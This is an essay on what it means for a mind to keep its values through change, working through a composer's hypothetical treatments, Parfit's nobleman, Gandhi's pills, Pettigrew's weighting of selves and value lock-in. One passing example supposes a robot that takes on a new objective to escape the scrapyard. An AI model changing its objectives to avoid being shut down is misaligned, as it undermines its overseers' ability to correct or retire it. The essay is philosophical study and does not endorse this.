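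Suppose she thinks about the four lives and commits herself to preferring a balanced life to one spent mostly on music. If she means it, an idealization that ignored this commitment would no longer be an acceptable improvement of the person she has become. That excludes the self who read the biography first. The other two idealized selves agree that the balanced life is better than the musical one, so four of the six comparisons are now settled instead of three. A drug that made her prefer the musical life would now reverse one of her values, but it would not have done so the week before, when she had no definite ranking of the two lives.

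## What would count as having kept one's values

Suppose the composer has the treatment and a year later asks the doctor whether she has kept her values. An engineer would compare the chess robot's utility function before and after a change, but the doctor has no such function to compare and must first decide what "kept" should mean. There are at least six possible tests.

1. Same ranking: for any two outcomes, she ranks them now as she ranked them before.
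2. Same behaviour: in any situation, she would now do what she would have done before.
3. Earlier approval: her earlier self, knowing what the treatment would do to her motives, approved of the change.
4. Later approval: her present self approves of the change.
5. Acceptable steps: the change came in stages, and at each stage the person she was then found the next stage acceptable.
6. Right process: the change came about in the right way, for example through her own thinking and not through somebody else's manipulation.

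The ranking test is enough for the robot, because its function ranks everything, but every test gives strange results in some cases when applied to the composer.

### Rankings and behaviour

The ranking test covers only what people care about for its own sake, so the doctor should ignore changes in what the composer wants merely as a means. A larger problem is that the composer never ranked many of the outcomes she cares about. After she committed to preferring a balanced life to one spent mostly on music, she had settled four of the six comparisons between the four lives she considered. She had not settled how a life spent mostly with her brother compares with either of those two. We can adapt the test by requiring only that every ranking she definitely had still holds. Three complete orders of the lives would then pass. All three rank the bliss machine last, but one ranks the life with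 her brother first, one second and one third.

The vaguer a person's values are, therefore, the easier it is for them to pass the adapted test. Someone with no definite rankings would pass it whatever happened to them. That is the right result if they had no values to lose, but the composer cannot learn much from the test about the close trade-offs that worried her.

The behaviour test has to compare behaviour in the same situations, because circumstances alone can make people act differently. Someone who obeys a gunman has not taken on the gunman's values. Even with that condition, the test is too strict. When the chess robot gets a better search algorithm, it plays different moves from the same positions, though its only goal is still to win. Any treatment that improved the composer's memory or planning would change what she does, and there would be little point in the treatment if it didn't.

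The test can also be too easy to pass. A Parkinson's patient who is horrified that he gambles against his will would pass it if a second drug removed his horror but left his gambling unchanged, even though he would no longer mind losing his family's savings.

People also vary from one occasion to the next, so the doctor would have to compare how often the composer makes a given choice before and after the treatment. Suppose she took the cautious option 70% of the time before and 65% after. The doctor would need records of nearly 1,400 choices from each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop at the usual level of statistical significance. Behaviour is useful evidence about values, but keeping one's values is not the same as continuing to behave as before.

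### The nobleman and his wife

The earlier self and the later self can approve of different things. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagined a nineteenth-century Russian who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and wants to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He then asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think that he has ceased to exist. By middle age he has lost them, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

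The young man disapproved of this change before it happened, and we can suppose the older man is glad to have outgrown his youthful politics. Parfit thought the wife might well feel that she has obligations to two different people, and that doing what her husband now asks would betray the man she married.

Parfit compared the nobleman's wife with someone who has promised never to give a friend cigarettes, a promise that holds even when the friend begs, because addiction clouds his judgment. The nobleman's judgment is not clouded, and most people believe that a person of sound mind can always release others from promises made to him. So the wife can consistently feel bound only if she thinks that the man asking is not, in some sense, the man she promised. Parfit thought this view more plausible if a person's identity over time consists of psychological links that can weaken, but he did not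 claim that it follows.

In *Parfit and the Russians*, Beck (1989) objected that Parfit applied his idea to only one side of the promise. If the older man is a different self, the young man had no right to give away the older man's inheritance, since nobody can bind another person by a promise. The wife will also have changed in twenty years, so she may no longer be bound by what her younger self said. The husband has lost his socialism but kept some of his memories, projects and character traits, so he should keep some right to release her. Beck added that if the husband's change of ideals amounts to a death, she is his widow, and the document gives his widow no power to revoke it.

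These objections are about who can bind whom. Parfit and Beck agree that the nobleman's ideals have changed. He once preferred that the peasants have the land and now prefers to keep it, which clearly reverses a definite ranking. They dispute which of his wishes his wife should follow. By contrast, the robot facing the scrapyard approves of its new function beforehand, and its successor would approve too, but the successor would have a different objective, so approving of a change is different from keeping the same values.

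Dementia makes the conflict practical. Franklin-Hall (2024) points out in *Remaining True to Ourselves* that people in its later stages may lose values they used to hold, and their caregivers must decide whether those values still count. We don't ordinarily consult a person's former values, but illness doesn't usually seem like a good reason to give values up.

Earlier approval also requires the earlier self to understand what she is approving. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in 2014 that this is sometimes impossible. Paul's examples of transformative experiences, as Ammann (2023) summarizes them in *1. Premise one*, include becoming a parent, living in a completely unfamiliar culture and coming close to death. Such experiences permanently change people, including what they value, in ways they can hardly imagine beforehand. A woman without children can find out how much sleep parents lose,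 but not what it would be like for her to love a particular child. She may need to know that to say how good the life would be, even by her present values. Asking parents would help her no more than asking former patients would help the composer.

This is a serious problem for the realistic method, in which an agent foresees its life after the change and scores that life by its present standard. The problem is worst where the value of a change depends on what the new life feels like. The composer, by contrast, does not need to know how constant bliss feels to reject a machine that would leave her without music or her brother, if those are what she cares about. The nobleman also knew well enough that he was afraid the peasants would not get the land. The Parkinson's patient who chose between two stimulated states had already lived in both, so he could give a kind of approval that a first-time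 parent cannot.

### Why the later self is easy to please

Ammann contrasts two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something. He listens attentively for several weeks, struggles at first, and slowly comes to hear what a friend hears in the music. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. Both now love the music and may be glad they changed.

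Later approval of a change cannot distinguish these cases. The more effective brainwashing is, the more sincerely its victims approve of the result, so a perfect technique would always pass a test based on approval. The same error occurs when the hedonistic chess program scores a reset using the function it would have afterward.

However, a test that nearly everyone passes can still be informative when someone fails it. Suppose that 99% of patients approve of a treatment that left their values alone, and 95% approve of one that altered them. If the composer approves, the odds that the treatment left her values alone rise by a factor of only 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. If she disapproves, the odds that it altered them rise by a factor of 0.05/0.01, or 5. The doctor should therefore treat her disapproval as stronger evidence than her approval, as long as she is objecting to what happened to her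 motives rather than to a side effect such as headaches.

Requiring approval from both selves would exclude the nobleman's change, and Elsa's too if she would have objected beforehand. But it would still count the robot that takes a new function to escape the scrapyard as having kept its values, along with someone who volunteers for the cult because they are tired of deciding things for themselves. Approval from both selves makes a change easier to defend, but it doesn't reduce how much the values have changed.

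### Gandhi's pills

A change that nobody would accept all at once may be acceptable at every step. Scott Alexander's 2012 blog post *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* illustrates this with a story about Gandhi. Gandhi would refuse $1 million to take a pill that turned him into a murderer. But he would accept $1 million to take a pill that made him only 1% less reluctant to murder, because he would still be very peaceful and could save lives by giving the money away. He is then offered the same deal again.

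Suppose Gandhi is willing to take five pills for $5 million, because 95% of his original reluctance to kill is the lowest level at which he can be sure of still pursuing his ideals. A Gandhi at 95%, who cares a little less about pacifism, then decides whether to take a sixth. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a successor up to five points less reluctant than himself, the 95% Gandhi takes five more pills, and so does the 90% Gandhi. After twenty rounds he has taken 100 pills, earned $100 million and lost all his reluctance to kill. Each Gandhi found his own step acceptable, but the original Gandhi would have been appalled by the outcome.

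If the original Gandhi simply planned to stop at five pills, he would be making the ignorant chess program's mistake, because he would be predicting his later choices from values he would no longer have. If he predicts them correctly, he will see that his real options are no pills or a hundred, and he should refuse the first one. That seems a waste, since he could have had $5 million for a change in his values that he finds acceptable.

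Gandhi could get this better option by committing to stop at five pills. He could swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend with instructions to destroy them if he takes a sixth. The 95% Gandhi must stand to lose more by breaking the commitment than he would gain by going on. Gandhi must also commit before he starts, because the 95% Gandhi would prefer to make a similar commitment at 90%. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the Schelling point, here an arbitrary point that gains special importance as a dividing line. 95% may be no more special than 94%, but either limit would prevent the slide.

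The fence works because it limits how far Gandhi can move from his starting point. If the limit were five points from the previous Gandhi, twenty permitted steps could add up to a hundred points, but a limit of five points from the original keeps him at 95% or above however many steps he takes. Parfit drew a similar distinction between connectedness and continuity. A woman's memory connects her directly to a past day if she remembers it, and makes her continuous with that day if, on every day since, she has remembered the day before. An old woman can therefore be continuous with the child she once was even if she remembers nothing of that child's life. The test of acceptable steps requires only something like continuity, while the fence keeps Gandhi strongly connected to where he began.

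If a mind has gaps in its ranking, two changes can also reverse a preference that neither would reverse alone. Suppose the composer would definitely give up four finished bars of music for an evening with her brother. One course of treatment leaves her with no preference either way, and a second leaves her definitely refusing. The first only created a gap and the second only filled it, but together they reversed a definite ranking. To prevent this, the doctor could compare each result with the composer as she was before any treatment, or reject any course that leaves a definite ranking unsettled. The second rule is safe over any number of steps, because if every step keeps all the definite rankings, the whole series does too.

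### Growth, and who directs it

People gain values throughout their lives, and these comparisons with the past could make any new value look like a loss. Ammann distinguishes three ways people gain values. In value replacement, a new value takes the place of an old one, as when Anna comes to think animals matter morally and stops eating meat. In value development, someone adds a value without giving one up, as when Bob, who values courage, comes to value compassion too. In value refinement, an existing value becomes more detailed. Clara used to think honesty meant not knowingly saying false things, and now thinks it also rules out misleading people with true statements.

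We can't tell from the labels alone whether a change kept the old values. If Clara never had a view about misleading truths, she has filled a gap. But if she used to be sure that they were all right, she has reversed a ranking. Bob still values courage, but if he once definitely preferred fighting to retreating and now retreats out of pity for the enemy, he has also reversed a ranking. Anna's change is the clearest loss, although she would call it progress.

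Ammann counts all three as genuine changes because each could have gone differently. Clara might have decided that white lies are harmless. A child who hates violence might become a pacifist, or might come to think that only a powerful state can keep the peace. If only one outcome had been possible, we could say that the child had the adult's value all along in a hidden form. Ammann thinks this cannot be true of every value a person will ever have, because people meet situations they could not represent before, and so could not have had even a hidden attitude towards them.

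Ammann answers the objection that deeper values stay fixed beneath such changes by arguing that we can posit a deeper value to explain any change, so the explanation predicts nothing. Garry may have always wanted pleasure and, in learning to love poetry, only found another way to get it, but knowing this does not tell us whether he will also take up jazz. The doctor faces the same problem if the composer's records list only "a good life" as what she values, because she will then pass the ranking test whatever the treatment does to her.

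Whether a change in values was good may depend on whether it is judged by the old values or the new ones, so Ammann looks at how the change came about. In *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, Ammann claims that some value changes are legitimate and others are not. The proposed criterion is how far people direct the process themselves and can slow, stop or redirect it. Daniel could have given up on jazz at any time, while the cult deliberately weakened Elsa's ability to leave. A third person, Finley, becomes obsessed with jazz after a website keeps recommending videos about it. Nobody coerces Finley, but the company designed its recommendations largely to make money, and such recommendations can encourage compulsive viewing. Ammann places this case between the other two and offers the criterion only as a starting point.

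Gandhi's slide is a difficult case for this view. He chooses every pill freely and could stop before any of them, but he loses the wish to stop. So it isn't enough that people could halt a change, because the change may remove their reasons for halting it. But Daniel also becomes less willing to give up jazz as he comes to love it. One possible difference is that Daniel's wish to continue grows because he hears more in the music, while Gandhi learns nothing about killing from the pills. That would make understanding part of the right process, and people will disagree about what counts as understanding, for example whether the readers whom the novel turns into egoists have gained any.

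*The Problem of Self-Creation* (Callard 2018) adapts an argument by the philosopher Galen Strawson into a puzzle about how anyone could direct a change in their own values. If a new value follows from the values someone already has, they have only worked out what they were already committed to, so their values have not really changed. If it does not follow, it came to them by accident or through outside influence, so they did not direct the change.

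Suppose the composer hates administration but comes to value it because running a festival is the only way to get new music heard. If she cares more about new music than she dislikes administration, her old values already required the change. If she does not, we need to explain why she embraced administration instead of giving up on new music. If she did so on a whim, what she became was a matter of luck. Approving of the new value does not solve the problem either, because she may conclude that someone with her other values ought to care about politics and still not care about it.

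Callard answers that in what she calls aspiration, the later self sets the standard for the earlier one, and that the puzzle wrongly assumes the reverse. For example, a student signs up for a class on classical music with only a vague sense that it has something valuable to offer. She pinches herself to stay awake at concerts and works for her teacher's approval. Someone who loved music would need to do neither, but she is trying to become that person and judges her efforts by that person's standard. Her later love of music is new, because it did not follow from what she valued before, but it is also her own work, because her earlier efforts were aimed at it.

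Callard holds that the student's present wishes and her inkling of the music's worth cause what she does, so the future is not causing the past. The later self only supplies the standard by which her efforts succeed or fail. Another suggestion is that the music's value could guide her directly, without any future self. Callard thinks this explains too little, because pinching oneself is normally a sign of not appreciating music. It counts as a response to the music's value only as a step towards hearing it properly.

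Callard's account explains how people can take part in changes they cannot fully foresee, which is the situation Paul described. It is less helpful for telling good changes from bad ones. If Elsa had come to the cult with an inkling that its way of life was worth having, and had worked hard at its exercises, she could describe herself just as the music student does. If the composer feels drawn both to a convent and to conducting, the nun and the conductor she might become would each approve of the path she had taken, so their approval would not help the composer choose between them.

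Callard also distinguishes the ship of Theseus from Neurath's boat, named after the philosopher Otto Neurath. The ship of Theseus has to stay the same ship, so the replacement for each rotten plank must have the same shape. Neurath's boat never comes into port, and its only requirement is that the sailors on board do the rebuilding. They could turn a rowing boat into a much larger ship. Under the process test, a person's values are like Neurath's boat. Someone who passes the test has changed by their own efforts, but they may have kept very little of what they originally valued.

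This matters less where the composer's values had gaps, because there was nothing there to replace. Callard discusses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man torn between caring for his mother and fighting for his country. She argues that if he chooses his mother, he has not created a new value, because he already cared about her deeply. Similarly, when the composer settled on a balanced life, she decided a question that her concern for music and for her brother had left open, without beginning to care about anything new.

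### Judges who prefer good changes

To apply the process test, someone has to judge whether a change distorted a person or let them become more fully themselves. The doctor might ask the composer's friends, but experiments suggest their answers would depend partly on whether they liked what she had become.

In 2014 George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe asked 130 people about imaginary individuals who had changed for the better or for the worse, and asked another 201 people about changes related to politics. Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated both experiments with 803 Americans. Each participant read about four morally good changes, four bad ones and four neutral ones, such as a change in someone's taste in pets. They said whether each change came from the person's true self (their deepest, most essential part), from a surface self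 picked up from society, or from neither. On average, participants attributed 2.72 of the four good changes to the true self, 2.14 of the bad ones and 1.46 of the neutral ones. When the change concerned alcoholism, 65% attributed a good change to the true self and 35% a bad one. The difference between good and bad changes was smaller than in the original study, and it did not appear for two of the eight moral topics, which concerned a boss and a romantic partner.

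The experimenters chose the labels "good" and "bad" in that experiment. The political experiment used changes that people disagree about. Some moved towards conservative values, as when an atheist becomes religious, and others towards liberal ones, as when a sexist becomes egalitarian. Participants rated on a nine-point scale how far each person's true self had emerged.

| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
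|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.11 | 4.89 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.57 | 6.63 |

This effect was much larger than in the original study. Liberals and conservatives read the same descriptions but disagreed about which changes revealed the person. They can't all be right, even if people really are good underneath and improvements do reveal who they are. In another study, people read about a man who believed that homosexuality was wrong but was attracted to other men. Liberals were more likely to regard the attraction as his true self, while conservatives were more likely to choose the belief.

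A person's own view seems to matter surprisingly little when others judge what that person's true self wants. The Experimental Philosophy Blog discusses someone who is drawn both to using heroin and to abstaining. People tend to identify the true self with the wish to abstain, whichever desire the person rejects. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) links the same tendency to judgments about what a person values, which also vary with the judge's moral views. A friend's report of the composer's values may therefore partly reflect the friend's own.

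Research on personal identity has found a related pattern. In experiments by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, which Heiphetz, Strohminger and Young (2017) describe, adults imagined changes in another person's traits and thought that moral changes would alter the person most, more than changes in personality or the loss of memories. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* reports that one version of the task involved a brain transplant. Strohminger and Nichols then studied the relatives of people with dementia, including Alzheimer's disease, and with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which mainly attacks the nerves that control movement. *Putting your money where your self is* reports that moral changes again strongly affected whether relatives thought the patient was still the same person.

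Memories and tastes, as well as moral traits, can affect whether someone seems to be the same person. *The moral self and moral duties* mentions an experiment in which people judged that a man whose brain was moved to a new body was still the same man if he kept his memories, but not if the surgeons had erased them. *The Aesthetic Self* found that a change of taste in music or art could also make someone seem a different person, at least when each participant considered only one change. It is also unclear which traits are moral, since the original studies counted conscientiousness as a moral trait and other psychologists treat it as part of personality.

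None of these studies asked people whether someone's values had stayed the same, a narrower question than whether someone is the same person or has revealed their true self. But the studies suggest how the composer's friends might misjudge whether she had kept her values. Suppose one treatment would make her willing to give up two more bars of music for an evening with her brother, and another would make her willing to give up two fewer. Although the changes are equal in size, her brother would probably say the first had brought out the real her and the second had turned her into someone else.

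### What the composer can still check

For a mind with no fixed ranking, the adapted ranking test best fits the ordinary meaning of "keeping", as long as every comparison uses the same starting point. Suppose the number of bars the composer would give up for an evening with her brother used to range from four to six, and now ranges from four and a half to five. She has kept both of her old limits and become more definite between them. If the range now runs from three to five, she has lost something, because she used to be sure about four. The doctor can reach both conclusions without asking anyone which change was better.

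The nobleman clearly fails this test, although he never had a complete ranking of outcomes either. How much authority his wife should give his earlier wishes is as much a moral question about promises and persons as one about his values.

Where the composer had no definite ranking, there is no earlier ranking to compare with her present one, so how she changed becomes more important. Suppose she now firmly prefers a life spent mostly with her brother to a balanced one. If she reached that view over months of evenings with him, and could have gone back to her desk at any time, we can reasonably say that she settled an open question for herself. If she woke from the treatment with that preference, the treatment settled it for her. She didn't lose a value in either case. Whether the difference matters depends on how she thinks such questions should be settled, and her views on that may also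 have gaps.

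## What minds without fixed objectives could do to preserve their values

The doctor can check whether one treatment has reversed a ranking that the composer definitely had. But if the composer wants a hundred treatments, or uploads her mind and goes on improving herself for centuries, she will want to prevent losses, which is harder than detecting them afterwards. Unlike the chess robot, she has no fixed function to leave alone, but she could try to hold something else steady.

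### Correcting towards a stored copy

The closest substitute for a fixed objective is a record of what she was like at the start. If she uploads, this can be an unmodified copy of her whole mind. *AGI and Lock-In*, which examines how long advanced AI could keep a set of values in force, suggests that people could preserve human minds and consult them about future choices. Digital error correction would keep the record accurate. If a computer stores every digit three times and each copy has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, at least two of the three will be wrong only about three times in a million.

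A perfect record does not preserve the composer's values by itself, because the composer who is awake and learning goes on changing. She has to keep correcting herself towards the record, and a toy model illustrates how much difference that could make. In the model, her values are a position on a line, starting at 0, and each round of enhancement moves her one unit left or right at random. The moves partly cancel out, so her typical distance from the start is the square root of the number of rounds. If she closes a tenth of the gap between herself and the record before each move, a typical distance of d shrinks to 0.9d, and the random move then adds 1 to its square. The distance stops growing when d² = 0.81d² + 1, which makes d about 2.3.

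| How she changes | Typical distance after 100 rounds | After 10,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Random moves of size 1 | 10 | 100 |
| Random moves of size 0.5 | 5 | 50 |
| Random moves of size 1, closing a tenth of the gap each time | 2.3 | 2.3 |

Smaller moves only delay the drift, since moves half the size take her just as far in four times as many rounds. A pull stops the drift as long as it is tied to her starting point, like Gandhi's fence, and not to a copy that she keeps updating.

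Nobody has measured real values drifting in this way, and the model requires a way to measure how far apart two sets of values are. One proposal is to ask both versions of a person many questions and add up the importance of those they answer differently. Suppose one course of treatment changes ten of the composer's answers about food, and another changes two of her answers about her brother. If every question counts equally, the first course changed her values five times as much as the second. If a question about her brother counts twenty times as much as one about food, the second changed them four times as much as the first. The doctor could use the composer's original weights, but those may be no more definite than the number of bars an evening is worth.

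Consulting the copy is also harder than reading a file, because the doctor has to run it to get an answer. Running it changes it, so he would have to restart it from the saved state each time. The copy would know nothing that had happened since it was made, so he would have to explain the situation first, and if people construct many of their preferences when asked, his explanation could shape the reply. He could run the copy 100 times with different explanations. If 98 runs rejected a proposed change, he would have learned something about the composer, but a split of 55 to 45 might only reflect how he had explained the situation. He would also be waking a person 100 times in a world where everyone she knew had changed or died, which is hard to justify even if she agreed to it beforehand.

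### Small steps that somebody can undo

In an online discussion of self-modifying machines, one commenter listed the precautions they would take when modifying themselves. They would make only reversible changes, have an outside system undo each one after a short fixed period, and study the records of the trial before deciding whether to accept the change. They would also store copies of themselves from different times and let those copies veto new changes.

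The outside system matters because the changed person may not want to go back. If the composer could extend her own trial, she would never end a treatment that made her love it. If somebody else ends it, she decides with her old motives and evidence of how she lived under the new ones. This is the realistic method with a test run instead of a forecast. Trials are especially useful if people learn to alter brains precisely before they understand what the alterations do, which seems likely because changing a part is usually easier than understanding it. Another commenter doubted that many people would accept changes whose results they could not foresee, but patients already accept drugs and brain stimulation with uncertain effects on their motives.

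The doctor could also erase her memory of the trial, since she might otherwise keep conclusions she drew during it. But she would then be judging a diary that read as if a stranger had written it.

The commenter also saw how the vetoes could fail. Suppose three old copies exist and a majority decides. Someone who wants a drastic change could first propose ten harmless ones and store a new copy after each. The new copies would then outvote the old ones ten to three. If any single copy can veto a change, nobody can outvote the old ones, but progress may stop. Twenty copies that each have an independent 5% chance of objecting to a harmless change will let it through only 36% of the time. The composer could avoid both problems by giving a veto to only her two or three oldest copies, but those copies will understand the proposals least.

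### Guarding the settled part

If she does not want her old copies to rule on everything, she could protect only the rankings on which all her acceptable ideal selves agree, and let the rest change. Before each treatment, the doctor would list these rankings, predict how she would rank the same options afterwards, and refuse any treatment that would reverse one of the rankings or leave it unsettled. This suits a mind whose values have gaps, because nobody has to invent answers for the gaps before protecting the rankings that are settled.

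The list needs a rule for new entries. When the composer committed herself to preferring a balanced life to one spent mostly on music, she settled one of her open questions. If the doctor adds every such answer to the list and never removes any, after enough rounds she will have no open questions left. An answer she gave on a whim would then have the same protection as her love for her brother. If he protects only the original list, her later commitments can gradually disappear, including some she made with great care.

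Outsiders can also exploit the questions her values leave open. Suppose a company sells her a hundred memory upgrades, each of which settles one of these questions in favour of buying more from the company. None of them reverses a protected ranking. She ends up a devoted customer, but she still prefers all three of her possible lives to the bliss machine, so the doctor has no grounds to object.

One proposal for resisting this kind of pressure is to settle open questions using inherited instincts, such as fondness for happy children, kittens and gardens. Culture and advertising change these much less than they change opinions. Engineers could edit the instincts too, so the proposal gives weight to an inherited change in values only if the altered people could still live at least as well with stone-age technology as an evolved species would. That would rule out most implants and many genetic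 changes as sources of new values. But instincts include cruelty to outsiders as well as kindness to children, and they are unlikely to settle how many copies of herself the composer should make.

### Keeping a way of deciding

A person could instead protect how they answer open questions. *Ah Motiva 2* calls this a process value, a value about how to make decisions or changes rather than which outcome should result. Someone can want a parliament to set the budget without having any ranking of possible budgets. We could work out a ranking afterwards from what the parliament decided, but to know it in advance we might have to simulate the whole debate. A process value can therefore guide people through problems nobody had thought of when they adopted it.

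The composer's process might be to make no lasting change until she has waited a month, argued about it with her brother and a sceptical friend, and considered it both at her desk and away from it. This would have helped her when she disagreed with herself on Monday and Friday, because she would have considered the change in both moods before making it.

A process can also lose its power without anybody repealing it. *Ah Motiva 2* imagines a parliament that cannot understand a powerful new technology. Its procedures seem complete to its members, since it can deal with anything they bring up. But power moves to whoever controls the technology, and their values replace the parliament's. If the technology is a new way of thinking, there is no factory to inspect, and police could enforce a ban only if they understood the new thinking well enough to recognize it in disguise. *Ah Motiva 2* concludes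 that a process value is stable only if the process can take in new ways of thinking as well as new inventions.

The composer would find this condition hard to meet. After a few treatments, her friend may no longer be able to follow her reasoning. They would still talk, but the talks would no longer affect her decisions. She could ask the friend to have the treatment too, or find a cleverer sceptic. Either way, she would have to judge what had mattered about the old arrangement, which might have been the scepticism, the friendship or simply the delay. A process that can change itself may also abolish itself, as a parliament can vote to hand its powers to a dictator. She could forbid that outcome, but she would then have one more fixed ranking to protect.

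In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) apply a similar idea to AI systems that influence what their users want by recommending videos or giving advice. They argue that designers should govern how preferences change instead of treating them as fixed targets. They want the changes to be coherent, well informed, resistant to manipulation and acceptable to the user on reflection, and to leave the user with more power to act. These aims can conflict. The composer might become more coherent by dropping one of her two great loves, and she might later approve of this on reflection.

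### Giving every self a share

Stored copies and protected lists favour the earlier self. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) treats a person as a group of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for them all. Each self's utility for an outcome has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. The person should choose the option with the highest weighted average utility, allowing for how likely each outcome is.

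In his main example, Aneri can become a conservation officer or train for the police. She now values the conservation job at 5 and the police job at 3, because police work leaves little room for self-direction. If she joins the police, she will probably come to care more about conformity and value the police job at 10. If she chooses conservation, her values will stay the same. Suppose she ignores her past selves and gives her present self a weight of w and her future self a weight of 1 − w. The police job then scores 3w + 10(1 − w), and the conservation job scores 5, so the police job scores higher when w is below 5/7, or about 0.71. With equal weights, the police job scores 6.5 and she should join the police. With a weight of 0.8 on her present self, it scores 4.4 and she should choose conservation.

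Under this method, the composer's present values count but can be outweighed. *Choosing for Changing Selves* (Open for Debate, 2021), Pettigrew's short summary of the book, gives reasons for including past and future selves. Future selves have to live with the decision, and past selves may have made sacrifices that put the present self where it is. If the composer lost interest in music, she might still owe something to her teenage self, who gave up her weekends to practise. Pettigrew admits that these reasons do not determine exactly how much weight each self should get.

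The method also has to distinguish a real change in values from a passing temptation. Pettigrew discusses Bill, a lifelong atheist who, on his deathbed, wants a priest, and Brenda, an atheist who comes to believe in God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and dies after a car accident on the way home. Pettigrew thinks Brenda really changed, but that terror is tempting Bill to act against values he still holds.

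A future self who values a change strongly enough can outweigh the present one. Suppose the composer values refusing a treatment at 5 and having it at 3, but the treatment would make her value the result at 100. She should then accept unless her present self has more than about 98% of the weight. The hedonistic chess program made the same mistake in a purer form. In a paper on government nudges, Pettigrew offers his method as an alternative to the test of later approval. Weighting the selves reduces that test's main problem but doesn't remove it. His weights can differ between possible futures, so the composer could give almost no weight to a self that a cult or a drug would create. But she would then need some other test to decide which selves deserve weight.

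These calculations also assume that the selves' utilities are on one scale. Utility functions have an arbitrary zero and unit, as temperature scales do, so averaging two selves' numbers may be like averaging Celsius with Fahrenheit. If we lower every number for Aneri's future police self by 6, so that 10 becomes 4, that self still ranks everything in the same order. But with equal weights, the police job now scores 3.5 and loses.

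Pettigrew considers several ways to put the values of different selves on a common scale. Setting everyone's worst outcome at 0 and best at 1 fails because a man who kept imagining worse tortures would seem to value a lemon ice cream more each time. Looking for something that Aneri values equally before and after her values change, such as chocolate ice cream, fails because each complete outcome also includes her job. At most, the gap in value between chocolate and vanilla stays the same, which fixes the scale's unit but not its zero. Pettigrew instead proposes that Aneri compare changes in value with earlier gaps. She might judge that a certain life as a police officer has gained as much value for her as the difference she used to see between two other lives. Two suitable matches of this kind fix both the unit and the zero.

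This seems possible for Aneri, who would remember her old feelings well. A mind that had changed a hundred times might understand its first self no better than it would a stranger. Pettigrew also requires people to describe outcomes in enough detail to include everything any of their selves will ever care about, but the composer cannot list concerns that depend on concepts she hasn't learned yet. Even the value Aneri gives the police job now may be vague. If it could be anything from 2 to 4, her break-even weight could be anything from 0.63 to 0.83, and she has no definite answer for weights in between. Pettigrew leaves imprecise utilities for further work.

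### The price of holding still

A mind that preserves its values also preserves the accidents and errors in them. The philosopher William MacAskill compares society today to hot glass, which may cool into a beautiful shape or a deformed one and is then much harder to change. Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* (2022) calls it contentious that society is so malleable now, that anyone can shape future values, and that history moves from early plasticity to later rigidity. But a single mind that could edit itself could fix its own values whether or not history follows that pattern. *Is there anything we can do to make the longterm future go better* gives the example of a religious zealot who chooses to have unshakeable certainty in their faith, after which no argument or experience could show them they were mistaken.

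The model of drift shows why weaker safeguards have a similar drawback: they counteract learning as well as drift. Suppose the composer's values have a flaw, and the values she would have without it are 5 units away. If learning moves her 0.2 units towards them each round, she would get there in 25 rounds on average without any correction. But if she also closes a tenth of the gap between herself and the old copy each round, her progress stops after 2 units, where the pull back cancels what she learns.

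One reader of an essay on this problem suggested freezing people's final values as soon as the technology exists and letting only their views about means change. The reader argued, much as Hume did, that learning facts gives no reason to change a final value. The chess robot could follow this advice, but people would first have to separate their ends from their means. Someone two centuries ago might have been indifferent to slavery because of false beliefs about the people enslaved. They could have frozen their final values and still changed their mind after learning the truth. But if they simply didn't care about those people, freezing would have made their indifference permanent, and they might not have known which was true of them.

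Strict preservation would also mean avoiding any line of thought that might change a value, which rules out most moral philosophy and many novels. Death has so far limited how long any one person could hold a mistaken value, but strict preservation could make such errors last much longer. *AGI and Lock-In* estimates that AI-based institutions could pursue a chosen set of values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* quotes MacAskill's reason for a similar view, which is that software can be copied exactly and so need never die.

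### Rivals who do not bother

Preserving values takes time and resources. Suppose uploads who consult old copies of themselves before every change multiply by 2% a year, while those who skip the checks multiply by 3%. If the two groups start out equal, the careful ones make up 27% of the population after a century and less than 1% after five centuries. The population's values would have changed greatly even if every careful individual kept theirs.

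The careful ones might do better than this, because others can rely on their promises. But competition limits which changes can last. For example, people find it easier to kill enemies they see as less than human. Suppose genetic engineers could remove this capacity. Most people might welcome that in peacetime, but a country whose people kept the capacity would have an advantage in a war. The engineers could instead make it work only against groups that had dehumanized somebody first. People with this version could still defend themselves against people with the old one, and if everyone had it, it would stay dormant unless a misunderstanding or a successful lie set it off.

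### Choosing what to want

Once people can edit their drives, they have to decide which drives to have. C. S. Lewis warned about this in *The Abolition of Man*, where he imagined a generation of "conditioners" who learn to produce whatever conscience they like in everyone who comes after them. They might feel a duty to do this well, but they could also remove the sense of duty. Lewis wrote, "Duty itself is up for trial: it cannot also be the judge." He believed in an objective moral law, and he expected people who had given it up to fall back on their own pleasure.

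Carlsmith replies that a mind can judge changes to its own values without confusion. If somebody offers to make us love rocks and suffering instead of joy and beauty, we can refuse because we love joy and beauty and do not want a world full of suffering. We would judge the offer by our present values, just as the chess robot judged checkers by its present function.

This is a good answer when people's present values are definite. The composer would refuse a drug that made her indifferent to her brother, because he would be neglected. But suppose the doctor offers to remove one drive of her choice. On Monday she would remove her urge to work, which keeps spoiling her evenings with her brother. On Friday, absorbed in the score, she would remove her guilt about cancelling on him. Whichever edit she makes first also removes her motive for making the other, and she will be content with it afterwards.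 Her love for her brother and her music doesn't determine which edit is faithful to her values, so her choice depends on the day of her appointment.

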